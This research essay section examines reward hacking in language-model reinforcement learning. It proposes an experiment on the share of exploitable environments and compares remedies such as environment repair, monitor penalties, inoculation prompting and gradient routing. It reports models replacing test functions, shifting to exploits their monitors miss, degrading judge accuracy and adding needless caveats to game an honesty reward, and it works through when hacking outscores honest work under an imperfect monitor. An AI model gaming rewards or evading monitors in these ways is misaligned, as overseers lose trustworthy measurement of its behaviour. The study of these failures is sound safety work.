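### The experiment that would give the missing curve

The experiment needs a pool of environments that each come in two versions, one where an exploit earns reward and one where it doesn't. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers a way to build them with a wrapper that adds known exploits to an existing environment and lets a program check with certainty whether the model used one. The opportunity to use the exploit should be visible in both versions. Otherwise, the model could learn to tell them apart, and the experiment would measure that ability as well as the effect of the share of exploitable environments.

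The experimenter would then train copies of one model on the whole pool, with the exploitable version switched on for 0%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the mix by weight. Every copy would get the same tasks in the same order, with the same number of attempts. The faulty environments should be chosen at random from each level of difficulty, because an exploit gains most where honest work fails. If honest attempts succeed about 10% of the time, the simple rule predicts that hacking will start to grow when about 10% of the mix is exploitable, near the middle of this range. Anthropic found some kind of fault in more than 10% of its production environments, which suggests that the low end of the curve matters most in practice.

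The copy given 0% exploitable training controls for the effect of practice alone. Every copy should start with the same small tendency to use the exploit, which a few demonstrations could instill. Otherwise some copies might never try it, and the results would partly reflect which ones happened to discover it.

Two additions would separate effects that the basic design confounds. The first is to compare a copy trained at a 1% share for 3,000 updates with one trained at 10% for 300, since both make the same number of attempts in exploitable environments. If the two hacked equally often on held-out tests, after subtracting the rates of copies trained for equally long at 0%, the number of exposures would matter more than the share. The second is to train at each share twice, once with the same bug in all the exploitable environments and once with a different bug in each, to check whether the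 results from the multiplication questions hold for language models.

The held-out tests should range from coding tasks with familiar tools to tasks in other fields with a visible grader. The experimenter should record separately how often the model finds a flaw and how often it uses one it has found. The tests should be run on copies of the model saved throughout training, in case hacking peaks midway.

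Each share also needs repeated runs, because Li and colleagues could have reported either 2% or 56% if they had trained only one network at full sharing. Deng and colleagues estimate that one run of their 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 hours of computing on A100 chips. Ten similar runs at each of six shares would therefore take about 2,900 hours, less than a third of what they used for *SimHack*. Longer tasks with tools would take more computing, and a model of that size may be unable to learn a general strategy.

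The curve of hacking against the share of exploitable training would help to decide between the three views of how exploits spread. If models learn a general habit, hacking should rise on unfamiliar held-out tasks at about the same share as on familiar ones. If they learn separate techniques, hacking on unfamiliar tasks should stay nearly flat. If ordinary training is the main cause, hacking should already be elevated on both kinds of task at 0% and change little as the share increases.

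## Whether training can keep exploits from spreading

Without that curve, a developer can't tell how small the exploitable share must be to be harmless, so it has reason to limit the effect of any remaining faults. It can repair environments, penalise the hacks it detects, change what the model learns from them, or reward good conduct elsewhere in the training mix. Most experiments measure hacking only in the environment where researchers applied the remedy, so they can't show whether it limits transfer.

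### Repairing environments before and after training

Fixing environments works best before training, because a model can't earn reward for an exploit that the grader rejects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to hack faulty coding problems became more prone to wider misconduct, while models trained on patched versions did not.

Removing hacks from the examples a model imitates can matter as much as fixing the graders. *Countdown-Code* describes a Qwen2.5-7B model that was trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks. After reinforcement learning, it hacked in over 96% of attempts. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero, although the loophole was still open. The model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other remedy in the study. But clean examples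 can't protect a model that finds the exploit by itself, as two of the study's eight models did.

Developers can also make honest work succeed more often. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could replace the function that ran its tests. On problems it could initially solve 20% of the time, the model learned to hack in all ten runs. On an easier set, which it could initially solve 49% of the time, it learned to hack in six of ten runs, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Every problem was exploitable, so hacking would have raised average reward on both sets. Doubling the length of the easier runs made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. They probably helped because honest solutions had time to become common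 before the model discovered the exploit.

Repairing environments may help less if the model has already learned to hack. Training with a repaired grader stops reducing an exploit once the model no longer tries it there, because the covariance in the Price equation is then zero. The model may still try the exploit in environments unlike the repaired ones. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by going back to a version from before the unwanted behaviour appeared. An experimenter could measure how much of the habit survives repairs alone by training a hacking model further on repaired environments and testing it on held-out environments before and after.

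### Penalising or discarding detected hacks

If a developer can't find every fault in advance, it can run a monitor during training to flag attempts that look like hacks. The developer can then lower the reward for those attempts or leave them out of the update.

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of remedies for reward hacking, compares the two approaches on Qwen3-4B with the same loophole that Wong and colleagues later used. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. After training without a remedy, it hacked in 79%. The researchers trained three copies with each combination of monitor and remedy.

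| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With flagged attempts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of hacks | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe, which reads the model's internal activity | About 80% in the penalty runs | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| A second language model as judge | About 50% | No run ended above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

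Leaving a hack out of training removes its reward but does not discourage related behaviour. The model sometimes wrote a correct solution and also replaced the test function unnecessarily. Because the solutions were correct, the perfect monitor did not flag these attempts, and training kept reinforcing the habit of replacing the function. Penalising hacks instead largely prevented this.

The result also depends on how often the monitor is wrong. Wong and colleagues gave 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and subtracted 3 if the monitor flagged the attempt. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, including the penalty for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, hacking earns more than honest work once the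 monitor's accuracy drops below about 83%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to about 66%, but it also doubles the points lost to each false alarm. Inaccurate monitors already made the models in *Steering RL Training* worse at coding.

Three runs are too few to confirm such a threshold. In *Steering RL Training*, only one penalty run ended with more than 20% hacking. Its simulated monitor was 90% accurate, while the runs with a 70% accurate monitor stayed below 20% hacking.

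Neither study tests for transfer. *Steering RL Training* renames the test function between training and testing, but the loophole is the same. *Countdown-Code* provides more direct evidence. It applied this kind of penalty by reducing the reward for hacking, and the largest penalty prevented about two-thirds of the rise in hacking on HumanEval. The detector in this experiment was exact, because every hack in the arithmetic game changed a file and a program could check for changes.

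### Whether penalties teach hidden hacking

The main objection to penalties is that they may replace visible hacking with hacking the monitor misses. A penalty lowers the reward for detected exploits but not for undetected ones. The measured hack rate therefore falls whether the model has stopped hacking or has only switched to exploits the monitor misses. A model that has learned to evade one monitor might also evade monitoring in environments it never trained on.

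This has happened in several experiments besides the one in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model's reasoning. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment with a monitor that recognised only one of three kinds of exploit. Penalising that kind eliminated it, but the model then used another in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

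Wong and colleagues penalised whatever an ordinary probe or judge flagged, but most of their runs still learned to hack. Simulated monitors that made random errors worked as well or better, though they were no more accurate, presumably because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same attempts. So even if a developer keeps a separate monitor only for measurement, it may not stay reliable.

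One reply is that the monitors are too weak. The four judges that Wong and colleagues compared had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally remained more reliable during it. With the most capable judge, the final model solved 19.4% of the coding problems honestly, compared with 12.7% with the standard one. In two environments outside coding, the team then combined a stronger judge with a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. In one, a medical chatbot earned partial reward for agreeing with patients who were wrong, and the changes reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, a model earned reward for adding details to biographies, even invented ones. The original judge had no effect there, while the improved judge lowered hacking by 86 percentage points and an improved probe lowered it by only 9.

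In the coding runs, stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when the penalties relied on a probe, strengthening them also caused a larger change in the internal activity that the probe measured. Leaving flagged attempts out of training avoided that change but didn't stop all the hacking.

A model cannot evade an exact detector, such as the one in *Countdown-Code*. But a developer who knows an exploit well enough to detect every use of it can usually fix the environment instead. For unknown exploits, a more promising approach is to stop using the monitor's verdict as a reward, or to train without a monitor.

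### Asking for the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. The training prompts tell the model to use the exploit, and the developer removes this instruction when the model is deployed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that this works because rewarding a model for hacking teaches it little if it already hacks when told to. The exploit remains a response to the instruction and does not become the model's default. In terms of the earlier model, the instruction should weaken the coupling between hacking in training and behaviour under ordinary prompts.

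Wichers and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning models on flawed examples. One set contained mathematics problems where the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn either to solve the problem or to agree with the user. Across four such settings, the added instruction reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour models learned, without much harm to their learning of the intended skill. Instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning generally worked better.

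Inoculation gives less consistent results in reinforcement learning, where the instruction also changes which attempts the model makes. A model that hacks sooner has fewer honest successes to learn from. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave modest protection. After the instruction was removed, some copies of the model rarely hacked, while others hacked almost all the time. The most protective instruction also reduced coding performance the most. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated hacking at test time, but honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

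Those experiments tested for hacking on the training task or a close variant. *Shallow Beliefs* tests models beyond the training task, but for misconduct in general. Its inoculated Llama-3.3-70B models learned to hack but scored about the same on tests of misconduct as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models. The evidence that inoculation stops hacking from leading to other misconduct is therefore mixed, and neither study establishes that it stops hacking from spreading to other kinds of task.

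The same message did not work when it came from documents instead of a prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* trained models on about 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The models then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, they scored 0.37–0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25–0.36 for hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. The paper suggests that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad character. What a model says about hacking is therefore a poor guide to how the model will change once training rewards hacking.

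Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that inoculation requires a developer to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. If the faults in a mix of environments are unknown, the developer could tell the model in every environment to exploit any loopholes, but this would encourage hacking wherever it is rewarded and might leave the model with less practice at honest work. They also found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful instructions.

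### Confining the exploit to a removable part

Gradient routing also lets the model learn exploits, but it directs much of that learning into a part of the network that developers can delete. Ward and colleagues freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to remove. The model attempts its tasks with both sets switched on. If the monitor flags an attempt, the update changes only the removable set, at double strength. Otherwise, it changes both sets. The model also practises in a separate environment with no known exploits, with the removable set switched off.

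Let *U* stand for the update from unflagged attempts, *F* for the update from flagged ones and *A* for the update from the separate environment, each calculated for the neurons in question. Then

change in the kept set ∝ *U* + *A*

change in the removable set ∝ *U* + 2*F*

After training, the developer deletes the removable set. The monitor's output never affects the reward, so a hack gets the same reward whether or not the monitor catches it. This removes the incentive to evade the monitor, which is the main objection to penalties.

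In the experiment where 26% of attempts still contained undetected hacks despite a penalty, the model trained with gradient routing hacked in up to 38% of attempts before its extra neurons were deleted and in almost none afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems honestly than before reinforcement learning. A copy with the same extra neurons but no routing still hacked in about 22% of attempts after the deletion, so removing the neurons was not enough without routing.

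Why the undetected exploits also disappeared is harder to explain, since those attempts would have changed both sets. One explanation is that a model already earning reward from the detected exploit would gain little more from others. This fits the Countdown-Code runs, where the other exploits never became more common. But in some smaller experiments the model kept using undetected exploits throughout training, and deleting the removable set still reduced them. Ward and colleagues suggest that what the removable set learns from detected hacks may also make undetected ones more likely, which would leave less for the kept set to learn.

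That second explanation requires different exploits to share something inside the network. A monitor that catches a few kinds of exploit may help remove many more if models learn a general habit of satisfying graders, but if they learn separate techniques, the ones the monitor misses will survive in the kept set. Ward and colleagues report that what the removable set learned sometimes carried over to other kinds of hacking in other environments, which points to some shared basis. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap when they adjusted a model's internal activity as it worked. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, they report that adjustments derived from coding environments also reduced hacking in other domains.

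Gradient routing can leave useful skills in the removable set. When Ward and colleagues skipped the practice with the kept set alone, honest performance fell to near zero in two of six toy environments. Their comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank in a production run, because they chose environments where penalties were known to fail and used monitors that followed simple rules.

In their largest test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B to imitate coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the fine-tuned model never did, while the original model and a copy trained on perfectly filtered sessions each cheated on about 30% of them. They ran each training method only once, and they note that developers sometimes want a model to find exploits when explicitly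 asked.

### Rewarding good conduct elsewhere in the mix

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, offers the clearest evidence that a remedy can work outside the environments where developers apply it. The researchers devoted 5% of a model's training data to conversations that rewarded honesty and similar traits, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. A comparison model had the same starting point and the same amount of computing, but trained only on OpenAI's standard data.

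Jagadeesh and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across the 53 benchmarks. The model got better by a statistically significant margin on 30 of them and significantly worse on three. On the 16 benchmarks drawn from real user traffic, it improved on 14, but by only 3.6 points on average. The gains therefore extend to realistic tests, though they are smaller there than on artificial tests, which a model might recognise.

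In a second run, the added 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model's score on a test of impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less hacking, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The two models differed only in that 5%, which contained no coding tasks, so the improvement must have spread from the health conversations to coding. If the score is the share of attempts without a hack, the model still hacked in 60% of them.

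The team also tested whether the conversations themselves had caused the improvement. They trained another model on the original multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant gain on any of ten representative benchmarks. The improvement therefore seems to come from the rewards for good conduct, although none of the ten benchmarks measured reward hacking.

A model can also avoid hacking by declining the task. The model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests and 2.7% of everyday requests, while the comparison model refused 13.2% and 1.5%. Refusals can't account for most of the improvement, because when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, so a loss of programming ability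 doesn't explain why it hacked less.

This approach puts less pressure on a model to hide its hacks, because the added rewards don't depend on catching them. The team found no sign that the model had become harder to monitor. Rewards for good behavior can still be exploited, as Anthropic found when Mythos Preview added needless caveats to earn a reward for honesty.

The other 95% of the data was the same for both models, so the experiment did not vary how much of it was exploitable. It therefore can't show whether rewards for good conduct counteract the effect of rewarded exploits or lower a tendency to hack that has other causes. To find out, an experimenter could train copies of a model on two mixes, one with known faults and one with those faults repaired, each with and without the same added 5%. If rewards for good conduct counteract the effect of rewarded exploits, the addition should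 reduce hacking on held-out tests more in the faulty mix than in the repaired one.
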